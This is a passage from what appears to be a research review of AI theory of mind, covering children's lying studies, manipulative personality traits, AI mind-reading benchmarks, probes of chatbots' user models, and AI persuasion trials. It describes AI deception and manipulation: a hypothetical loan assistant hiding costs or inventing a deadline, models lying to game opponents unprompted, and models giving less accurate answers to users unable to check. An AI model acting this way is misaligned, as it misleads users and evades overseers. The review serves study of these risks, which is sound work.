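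*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes an advantage of an AI understanding people. Natural selection could not have made humans want to spread their genes as such, because until recently humans had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts such as honesty early, so these concepts are more likely to shape its motives. If so, understanding people makes good motives easier to instil. This doesn't refute Kumar and Garrabrant, because an AI needs to understand what a false belief is whether it is trying to avoid causing one or trying to cause one.

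Parts of their proposal still make sense for systems that learn from text. Developers can try to keep details of their tests and graders out of the training data, so that a system knows a lot about people in general but little about its own auditors. In the transit example, this would help keep the share of bad designs that look good from rising to 60%. Developers can also use a simulation or a physical measurement where it can replace human approval, and give scientific work to separate systems that never learn about people. Another possibility is "unlearning", which means further training a model so that it loses particular knowledge. Nguyen lists it among several promising ways to reduce the risks of theory of mind while keeping its benefits.

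### What children do when they learn to read minds

Psychologists have studied whether understanding other people makes someone more inclined to exploit them, starting with children who are just learning that others can have false beliefs.

Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested this question experimentally in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). A child hid a candy under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked wherever the child pointed, so the child could keep the candy only by lying. The researchers selected 42 children, about three years old, who had told the truth in all ten rounds.

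They randomly assigned these children to six sessions of one of two kinds of training. In one exercise, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, a child saw that a pencil box contained something other than pencils, and then had to work out what another person would expect to find in it. Children in the control group practised reasoning about quantities instead. Afterwards, the children who had learned about beliefs lied in about six rounds out of ten and the control group in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The effect lasted for more than a month.

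The children were randomly assigned to their training, so this is good evidence that understanding beliefs helped cause the lying. It is much weaker evidence that understanding gave them a new wish to deceive. They had been dismayed to lose the candy from the start, and the game did not reward honesty, so the training seems to have shown them how to get something they already wanted.

The control group's later behaviour supports this reading. Ding and colleagues repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the control children also lied more as the days went by. These children didn't catch up with the other group in that time, but they too seem to have learned to lie, through practice and the reward for lying.

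Gao and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which similar training led children to tell more polite lies. They studied 66 children aged nine and ten who had received a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag, and had truthfully told the giver that they didn't like it. One group then spent four weekly sessions discussing what characters in stories believed and intended, while the other discussed physical events. When the children got another bad present, the researchers gave them one point for politely lying about it and another for backing up the lie with a plausible explanation. The first group averaged 0.81 and the second 0.21. Six months later the scores were 0.38 and 0.44, so the effect had disappeared.

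That training taught children how beliefs work, but teachers also asked what a character could say or do to change someone's mind. In one story, a girl who wants a turn on a swing lies to the friend using it, saying that the friend's mother needs them at home. The children may have learned that lies are useful as well as how to tell them.

In *Lying and Theory of Mind*, Lee and Imuta (2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a real but small correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. Differences in theory of mind account for about 5% of the differences in lying. The link was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously, as one would expect if theory of mind mainly made children better at lying and had less effect on whether they chose to lie.

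It isn't clear which part of theory of mind matters most for lying. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, beginning just before they turned four. Children who understood that other people want different things, or that people can know only what they have had a chance to learn, went on to lie more, as did children with better self-control. Understanding false beliefs, which Ding and colleagues had taught children in their earlier experiment, did not predict later lying. The 2021 study didn't use random assignment, so it can't overturn that experiment, but it suggests that deception requires several abilities besides understanding false beliefs.

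### The link with kindness

Children with a better theory of mind are kinder on average, which suggests that understanding people does not incline children to exploit them. *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* summarises Imuta and colleagues' meta-analysis of 76 studies, which found that children aged 2 to 12 with a more advanced theory of mind were more likely to act to benefit others. The link was stronger in girls and in children aged six or over.

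People can also lie to help others. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the hiding game so that a lie would win something for another person. Among 109 children aged three to five, those who understood false beliefs better told more of these lies. Lee and Imuta found that the link between theory of mind and lying did not differ significantly between selfish and kind lies.

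The link between understanding people and kindness doesn't hold at every age. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked participants to help with an extra task and told them they could skip it. A better theory of mind was associated with more helping among children but less among adolescents. This suggests that understanding people doesn't always affect behaviour in the same way.

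### People who understand but don't care

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. They have measured both in people with two manipulative personality traits: Machiavellianism, a cynical and calculating readiness to deceive others, and psychopathy, which combines callousness with impulsiveness. If understanding people led to exploiting them, people with these traits should be unusually good at understanding others.

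On average, manipulative people don't seem to understand others better than other people do. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies of 5,328 people without psychiatric diagnoses. Affective empathy had a correlation of −0.29 with Machiavellianism and −0.35 with psychopathy, so more manipulative and callous people tended to feel less for others. The correlation between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy was only −0.09, so more Machiavellian people understood others about as well as average or slightly less well.

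Some studies link psychopathy to caring less about other people but not to understanding them less. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes a study by Lockwood and colleagues of 110 young adults, in which those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's emotions less but were no worse at taking their perspective. Autistic traits had the opposite pattern. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies got top marks on a test of theory of mind, but other boys did almost as well, so the test was too easy to reveal much. On a second task, about intentions in short animations, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored a little lower than a comparison group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

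Other studies link psychopathy to poorer understanding of others. In *Social Cognition Deficits and Psychopathic Traits in Young People*, a study of about 90 people seeking mental health treatment, those with more psychopathic traits did worse on a test of reading emotions (a correlation of −0.36). *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, a literature review, reports lower cognitive empathy in about 90% of the studies on psychopathy and about 80% of those on Machiavellianism. But more than half of the studies on narcissism linked it to slightly higher cognitive empathy, and the review adds that narcissists may use this ability to win the approval they need.

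The measurements are poor enough to leave some doubt. Shukla and Upadhyay combined studies that mostly used questionnaires, and they cite evidence that people's answers reflect their willingness to empathise more than their ability. *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* reports that some researchers have described Machiavellian people as excellent mind-readers, while others found no link between the trait and mind-reading ability, or a negative one.

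Still, the evidence links manipulation much more consistently to how much people care about others than to how well they understand them. Manipulators seem to understand other people about as well as anyone else does, or slightly worse, but they differ in feeling less for the people they use. Some people do combine manipulative traits with high empathy. Shukla and Upadhyay mention research that found these "dark empaths" were less aggressive than people with the same traits and little empathy.

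### How far this applies to AI

Someone who can predict another's beliefs has a better chance of planting a false one. This result is the most likely to carry over from children to AI because it depends on what deception requires, not on anything special about them. Nguyen cites Lee and Imuta's meta-analysis when warning that AI systems with an advanced theory of mind could deceive people more effectively. The meta-analysis supports that warning, but it doesn't imply that such systems would be more inclined to deceive.

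The size of the effects found in humans doesn't transfer to AI. A correlation of 0.23 describes ordinary differences among children, and an AI could be far better than any person at predicting people, or better in some respects and much worse in others. AI systems' scores on theory-of-mind tests don't show how well they would predict a real user. An AI can also mislead people without theory of mind. If developers reward a loan assistant for getting signatures, it could learn by trial and error that leaving out the total cost gets more of them, without representing what the borrower believes.

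The link between understanding people and being kind to them is even less certain to carry over to an AI. Children who understand that someone is upset often care about it already, so understanding helps them see when and how to help. An AI's motives come from its training. It may learn from human writing to respond kindly to distress, but the studies of children don't show that it will.

Psychopaths manipulate people because they want things from them, such as money, sex or status, and their lack of concern for others removes a restraint on how they get those things. An AI that understands feelings without sharing them resembles a psychopath only in part. If it didn't care about people but also wanted nothing from them, or from the world, it would have no reason to manipulate anyone.

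### Enabling manipulation without inclining a system to it

People who call theory of mind "dual-use" may mean that it enables a system to manipulate people or that it makes the system more inclined to. The human evidence supports the first claim but gives little support to the second. If some systems already have a reason to manipulate, though, enabling them is enough to make manipulation more common.

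Suppose training leaves one assistant in 20 with a goal that manipulation would serve. Such an assistant succeeds in manipulating 10% of its users if it has a poor model of them, and 40% if it has a good one. If every assistant has the same number of users, better user models raise the share of users who are manipulated from 0.5% to 2%, even though no assistant is more inclined to manipulate. But suppose that understanding human values also makes it easier to give assistants good goals, and that only one in 100 now has a bad one. The share would then be 0.4%, slightly below the original 0.5%. Whether better models of people do more good than harm therefore depends on how they affect both the share of assistants with bad goals and how often those assistants succeed in manipulating users.

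The first number is harder to reduce because of the oversight problem Garrabrant describes. When every assistant has a detailed model of its users, developers can't find the one bad assistant in 20 by looking for signs that it is modeling people.

A drive to understand people complicates the distinction between enabling manipulation and inclining a system toward it. The ability to understand people gives a system no reason to deceive them, but having that understanding as a final goal can, because some facts about people are easier to learn by deceiving them. When the curious assistant falsely told the borrower that the offer would end at midnight, its only aim was to learn how the borrower would react.

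## How well AI systems read people

How much good or harm a user model can do depends on how accurate it is. Researchers have mostly measured accuracy with psychological tests about characters in short stories. They have also studied whether language models can guess facts about the person who wrote a text, and whether chatbots make such guesses about their users without being asked.

### Four kinds of test

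The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief test. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The test-taker is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. Children begin to get this right at about age four. Younger children usually choose the box, because they know the marble is there.

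Higher-order tests cover reasoning about what one person thinks of another's mental state. An example of a second-order question is what Anne thinks Sally believes, and some tests go to five levels or more. An assistant would need second-order reasoning to work out that a borrower thinks the lender hasn't noticed a missed payment.

A faux pas test presents a story in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lisa, who visits her friend Jill's new house, calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. Jill has just bought them. To understand the story, a reader has to see both that Jill will feel hurt and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new.

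Other tests measure whether a model can track beliefs through a conversation. In FANToM, some characters miss part of what the others say, and the model has to remember who knows what. Under the strictest scoring, it gets credit for a type of question only if it correctly answers every question of that type about a story.

### The early dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models did about as well as children on false-belief tests. He later suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. In his 2024 study, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, as Ackerman notes in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026).

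Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that small changes to the stories reversed the results. In one type of story, a character reads a misleading label on a bag and forms a false belief about its contents. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see what was inside, the model still predicted that they would believe the label. He argued that such failures should count for more than a good average score.

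Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories in small steps to find out why models failed on them. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still understand false beliefs.

Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony, hints and stories about lies and misunderstandings. It did worse on faux pas, where a speaker offends someone without realizing it, but mainly because it was too cautious. Most of the wrong answers said the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew, and only 2 of 349 answers from the GPT models claimed that the speaker did. When the researchers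 asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 was right every time. Llama 2, a weaker model, had beaten people on the original faux pas test, apparently because it tended to answer that characters didn't know.

Strachan and colleagues also gave altered stories like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. A model that fails one of these stories may therefore be making a mistake that many people also make.

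### Where current models still fail

The original theory of mind tests have become too easy. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 all got perfect scores on first- and second-order versions of the Sally story. Claude also correctly answered every question about a set of stories with up to five levels of belief.

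De Haan and colleagues then wrote new altered stories, in case Ullman's were in the models' training data. The models did well on five of the seven kinds and failed almost completely on the other two. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it while he is away. When Adu returns, he should see at once that the flower is no longer on the chest. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest.

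*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task and also found them weak at judging what another person can perceive. The median score on those tasks was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although GPT-5.1 and the best Chinese models scored above 80% overall. Many questions from older tests were so easy that models averaged 90% or more on them. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so these scores may understate what they can do. The weakness matters more for a household robot than for a chat about a loan.

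Models still have some trouble with higher-order beliefs. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions from nine collections. GPT-5.6-Luna did best on Hi-ToM, a higher-order test, scoring 65% when guessing would score about 7%. It scored 72% on a two-choice version of FANToM. But these scores are a poor guide to progress, because GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, slightly outscored GPT-5.6-Luna across the nine collections.

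Ackerman used a game to test whether models can act on what others know. The player watches people move objects between containers and enter and leave a room. Someone then has to name the contents of one container, and a right answer earns their team a point. Before the answer, the player can give up half a point to tell someone what is inside or to ask someone, or can do nothing. To choose well, the player has to work out who already knows what is inside.

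Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the newest ones matched people at tracking what others knew but couldn't tell when they themselves lacked information and needed to ask. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every part of the game. The comparison group was only ten people, recruited through AI alignment chat channels, so the results don't show how models compare with people in general. The game still tests a skill that matters for an assistant, because an assistant that doesn't notice what it doesn't know about a borrower has no reason to ask.

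Models that reasoned in writing also lied to opponents more often. The scoring allowed this, but nobody had told them to do it.

### What a correct answer leaves open

A model can pass a test because it has seen the answer, a problem known as contamination. The Sally story and its many variants appear in books and papers, so they are probably in the training data. Claude's answer about the flower illustrates the risk, because Claude recognised the type of story and gave the usual answer when the details called for a different one. But contamination doesn't fully explain high scores. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of the published tests, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals.

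A model can also use a shortcut to predict what Sally will do. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough. They call this associative prediction. A causal theory of mind also represents how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, so it can predict what would happen if someone changed one of them.

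One way to distinguish the two is to change a problem's surface details but keep its logic. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), a character chooses between a nearby box and a distant basket, depending on which fruit they like and what they believe each container holds. In a second version, the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every situation in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, so a single causal model should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions about behaviour correlated at only 0.48 between the versions. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly matched (0.18). These tests date from November 2024, and several generations of models have followed.

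There is also evidence that newer models track beliefs. Ackerman made some scenarios harder by adding irrelevant events and others by making people's beliefs change more often. Models that had done well without writing out their reasoning got worse only when beliefs changed more often. A model that relied on a story's surface features would be less likely to show this pattern.

### From characters to other players

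An assistant has to work out what a borrower thinks from replies that its own words have influenced, whereas Sally, the character in the false-belief test, doesn't react to the person answering questions about her.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games to test part of the ability to read people. Models and people played against computer opponents that adapted to their moves. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponents varied in how many steps ahead they reasoned. In the employee game, all three older models that were asked to predict their opponent's move before choosing their own earned more as a result.

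An AI system can do well in a game by noticing patterns in its opponent's moves, without understanding what the opponent expects. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) therefore used hide-and-seek opponents whose expectations could be calculated exactly. When told what the opponent expected, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 96% of the time, up from 67% without that information. When it had to estimate the opponent's expectations from past moves, its average squared error was about twice that of always answering 50%. The tests were small (54 decisions in the first one), but they suggest that GPT-5.4 was much better at using an opponent's expectations than at working them out. An assistant with this weakness would do better to ask people what they believe than to guess from their behaviour.

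Models can also confuse what they know with what their partner knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each play someone with a different profession and try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. If only one player knows the other's profession, that player should choose the word that suits the other's profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time, but most of the 14 models succeeded in only 20–30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. An assistant that made the same mistake after reading a loan contract might not tell the borrower that the loan runs for seven years, because it assumed the borrower knew that too.

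*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wide gap between what models know about their partners and how well they act on it. Seven leading models controlled characters in a simulated house, where each character had private information and could send only a few messages. On the hard half of the tasks, no model completed any task three times out of three, although the models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about what their partners knew. But the researchers built these tasks largely from examples that models had already failed. On the standard half, the gap was reversed for Gemini-Flash, which completed 42.5% of its attempts but correctly answered only 27.5% of the belief questions. o3 completed 12.5% of its attempts and correctly answered 34.2% of the questions.

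In the test closest to manipulation, a model has to create a belief in someone else. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room, which they could achieve only by moving people and objects around. The task is based on ExploreToM, a program that searches for difficult stories about beliefs. GPT-4o had scored slightly above chance on those stories, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In the new task, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, although its success depended more on the setting than theirs did.

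Every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks more than the models' honesty. To create a false belief, a player has to control what the character sees, and people found that harder too. The characters also did only what the player directed, whereas a real borrower can ask questions, get a second opinion or lie. Moore and colleagues used a persuasion game called MindGames to test models in conversation, so their results belong with the evidence on persuasion.

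### Guessing who wrote a text

People reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. The inferences about education and socioeconomic status that Nguyen reports come from work by Robin Staab and colleagues, first released in 2023. In that work, language models also accurately inferred writers' age and gender. Anonymised text still contains enough clues for such inferences.

Weak clues can add up quickly. Suppose 20% of an assistant's users have low incomes. One user mentions waiting for Friday's wages, topping up a prepaid phone and visiting a pawnshop, and each of these is three times as common among users with low incomes as among other users. If the clues are independent, they raise the odds that this user has a low income from 1 to 4 to 27 to 4, a probability of 87%. But the clues may occur together. If the second and third add nothing to the first, the odds are only 3 to 4, a probability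 of 43%. A model that treats related clues as independent will overestimate the probability.

Researchers can check a model's guess about a borrower's age or income against records, but it is much harder to check whether the borrower is ashamed of their debts or wants reassurance, since the borrower may not be sure. Accurate guesses about traits like age and income are therefore weak evidence that a model understands what someone feels or wants. Nguyen expects that a more advanced theory of mind could let models also infer beliefs, preferences and tendencies.

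### Reading the model's picture of its user

A chatbot may make such guesses without ever stating them. As it processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and some of them carry information about the user. Researchers can extract this information with a linear probe, which is a very simple program trained on the activations:

1. They collect conversations in which they know the user's age group, for example.
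2. They run the language model on each conversation and record its activations at a chosen point.
3. They find the weights that best separate younger users from older ones.
4. They test the probe on conversations it hasn't seen.

For a trait with two possible values, the probe calculates:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ turns the total into a probability. If there are two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. A real model has thousands of activations at each point.

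The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might itself infer the user's age from traces of the text. If a weighted sum is enough to recover the age, the language model has probably already done most of the inference.

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a chatbot's representation of its users. According to Nguyen, the probes were almost perfectly accurate at first and averaged 80% accuracy on real conversations with people. Accuracy rose as a conversation went on.

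A probe with 80% accuracy can still misjudge many individuals. Suppose 10 in every 100 borrowers can't afford their repayments, and the probe correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of the other borrowers. It will flag 8 of the 10 who can't afford their repayments, but also 18 of the 90 who can. Only 8 of the 26 people it flags, or 31%, will be unable to afford their repayments.

The experiments Nguyen cites on story characters' beliefs also used probes, which worked better on larger models. Even Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards, accurately represented the point of view of someone who knows everything that happened in a story.

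### Whether the guesses affect the answers

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether it matters, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They can add a multiple of the probe's weights, for example, so that the activations resemble those for an older user:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the size of the change. If the change alters the model's advice more than changes of the same size in random directions do, the internal guess probably influences the model's output.

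Nguyen reports that steering models along the directions found by belief probes significantly changed how well they answered questions about false beliefs. In a setting closer to that of an assistant, Holmov and colleagues edited models' guesses about the user, which changed the models' travel suggestions and refusals. But the edits often disturbed other guesses too, and these unintended changes may explain some of the effect.

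Researchers can't read a closed model's activations, so they can study it only from outside. They can ask the same factual question many times, changing only the description of the user, and compare the answers with the correct one. Such tests can measure the pattern Street describes, in which models answer less accurately when users seem less able to check the answers. Such a user could benefit from a simpler answer, but not from a less accurate one.

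This behaviour has at least two possible explanations. The model may imitate its training text, in which poor information may appear more often alongside poorly informed people. Or human raters may have rewarded convincing mistakes when they couldn't check an answer, so that the model learned to give less careful answers to people who seemed unable to check. Comparing the model's answers, without examining its internals, isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. It also can't show whether the model estimated how much the user knew or just reacted to spelling mistakes and short words.

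A developer with access to the activations could investigate the last question by editing only the model's estimate of the borrower's education, leaving the message unchanged, and counting the errors in the answers. If errors became more common as the estimate was lowered, the model's representation of the user would be causing at least some of them.

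## Whether reading people makes AI more persuasive

An assistant that has correctly guessed a borrower's income and worries can choose its arguments to suit them. This makes it more persuasive only if different arguments persuade different borrowers, and if income and worries predict which ones will work. In the largest trials of AI persuasion, knowing about the individual added little to persuasion, much less than supplying facts about the topic did. But those trials used short conversations about politics, and some other experiments have found larger effects from knowing about the person.

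### How a persuasion trial works

Most trials follow the same steps:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as one about tax or immigration, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns them to talk with an AI that tries to persuade them, or to a control group that has no such conversation.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the persuasion group's.

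Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 61 and the control group at 52. The effect is 9 percentage points (pp). Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the AI with 11 pp, including the 2 pp by which answers drifted without it. The effect is an average, so everyone might have moved by 9 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 90. It doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

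Researchers measure the benefit of personalisation with a second random assignment. Some of the AIs receive information about the participant and others don't, and the benefit is the difference in how persuasive they are.

### Facts about the person and facts about the issue

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

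The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They trained others on earlier conversations labelled with the participants' views and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. In the third method, a separate model used all this information to choose the most promising reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp, and no method added more than 1 pp. Other changes had larger effects:

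| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted change of mind (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

The 0.43 percentage points measured in the trial is the added effect of giving the model extra information about the participant. A model without that information could still read the participant's messages and respond to their objections, so the figure doesn't capture the whole value of reading people.

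The fourth row of the table also involves a model of people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. They then used it to pick the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, roughly level with GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average. For the open-weight models, then, a model of what persuades people in general increased the persuasive effect several times as much as facts about the individual did.

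The persuasion strategies that depend most on understanding the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, were also less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing means presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing means drawing out the other person's experiences and listening without judging. The models did better by listing facts, though a nine-minute text chat may be a poor setting for those two strategies.

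The prompt to supply information seems to work by increasing the number of claims a model makes. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The prompt also made some models less accurate. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to about ten.

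These errors were probably a by-product. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it didn't become more persuasive.

### How many arguments can replace the right one

An example shows why information about the person might add so little to an AI's persuasiveness. Suppose the lender's assistant can tell borrowers that the loan lowers their monthly payment or that it replaces five bills with one. The first argument moves half of the borrowers by 12 percentage points and the other half by 4, and the second does the reverse.

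An assistant that picks between the two arguments at random moves borrowers by 8 percentage points (pp) on average, because the stronger argument for each borrower moves them by 12 pp and the weaker one by 4 pp. With a perfect user model, it would always pick the stronger argument and move them by 12 pp. If its user model is right 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 pp, which is 0.8 pp more than picking at random. But an assistant that makes both arguments to every borrower might get close to 12 pp without knowing anything about them.

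A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), lists this as one of three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. The other two are that each claim adds a little by itself, and that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The study's data can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, a user model should matter more when there is room for only one argument, as in a notification on the borrower's phone.

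### Against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, or 6.0 points more when counting only AI conversations from the same part of the study. The AI systems also beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

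The debaters spent about 95 seconds typing each 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap in persuasiveness. They let 43 of the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, which reduced its lead to 4.1 percentage points. In a separate group of conversations, they limited the AI to human speed and length, and it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.7).

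When messages were short, the AI's lead disappeared as its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This is evidence against the idea that the AI won by reading people better. If it had, it should have kept some advantage, because it could still have chosen the argument that suited the listener.

The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Of the 14 listener characteristics the researchers examined, only initial opinion and prior knowledge of the issue clearly changed the AI's advantage.

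Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. A borrower who hears 37 claims about a loan can't easily check them all, and a false one probably wouldn't make the assistant less trusted or less persuasive.

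The AI was also better at persuading people to give away real money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but the participants were deciding about only £1, so the result may not apply to a much larger decision, such as one about a seven-year loan.

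### A game that separates persuading from understanding

These trials don't show how well a persuader understood anyone, since a good list of facts can persuade people who think quite differently from one another. Moore and colleagues designed MindGames to separate understanding people from presenting good facts. They compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

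The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policies. In a typical game, the persuader wants policy A and the target starts out preferring C. The target lacks some of the facts and would choose B if it learned them all. The persuader wins only by revealing the right facts and holding back others, for example mentioning that A speeds up AI development, which this target likes, and that C reduces safety, which it dislikes.

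The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the revealed condition, but has to find out by asking in the hidden condition. Moore and colleagues call the skill this requires planning theory of mind, or using a causal understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them.

The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, the target was a computer program, or "rational bot", that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information, and chose whichever policy best suited its assigned values. In the second, people played the target's role and tried to follow assigned values. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's policy.

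| Target | What the persuader could see | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

A persuader who revealed facts at random would win about 7.5% to 10% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the bot's mental states. It asked the bot fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. When it was given the bot's mental states, it used that information much better than people did.

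Against human targets in the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game and still won half the games. Moore and colleagues found that o3 would have persuaded the rational bot in only 2% of the same conversations. People often volunteered what they wanted to know, and they sometimes did the persuader a favour when they lost nothing by it. They almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made, so o3 was not winning by confusing them.

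The table indicates that an AI can persuade people without working out what they think, but that being given an accurate picture of the target's mind can help it a great deal, as it did with the bot. It is less certain how much this helps with real people. In the second experiment, o3's improvement from 51% to 66% could have been chance. In the third, the jump from 43% to 94% rests on only 23 hidden and 18 revealed games, because the researchers excluded many games in which the target's first choice didn't match their values, and it is no longer statistically significant under looser exclusion rules. In both experiments with people, o3's lead over human persuaders was significant only in the revealed condition.

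Newer models may also no longer fail in the hidden condition, since they have become much better at tracking what others know in games like Ackerman's. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the failure could reflect weak planning more than a lack of theory of mind. A model that used revealed information as o3 does, and habitually asked for information it lacked, would be more persuasive than o3.

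### Evidence that knowing the person helps

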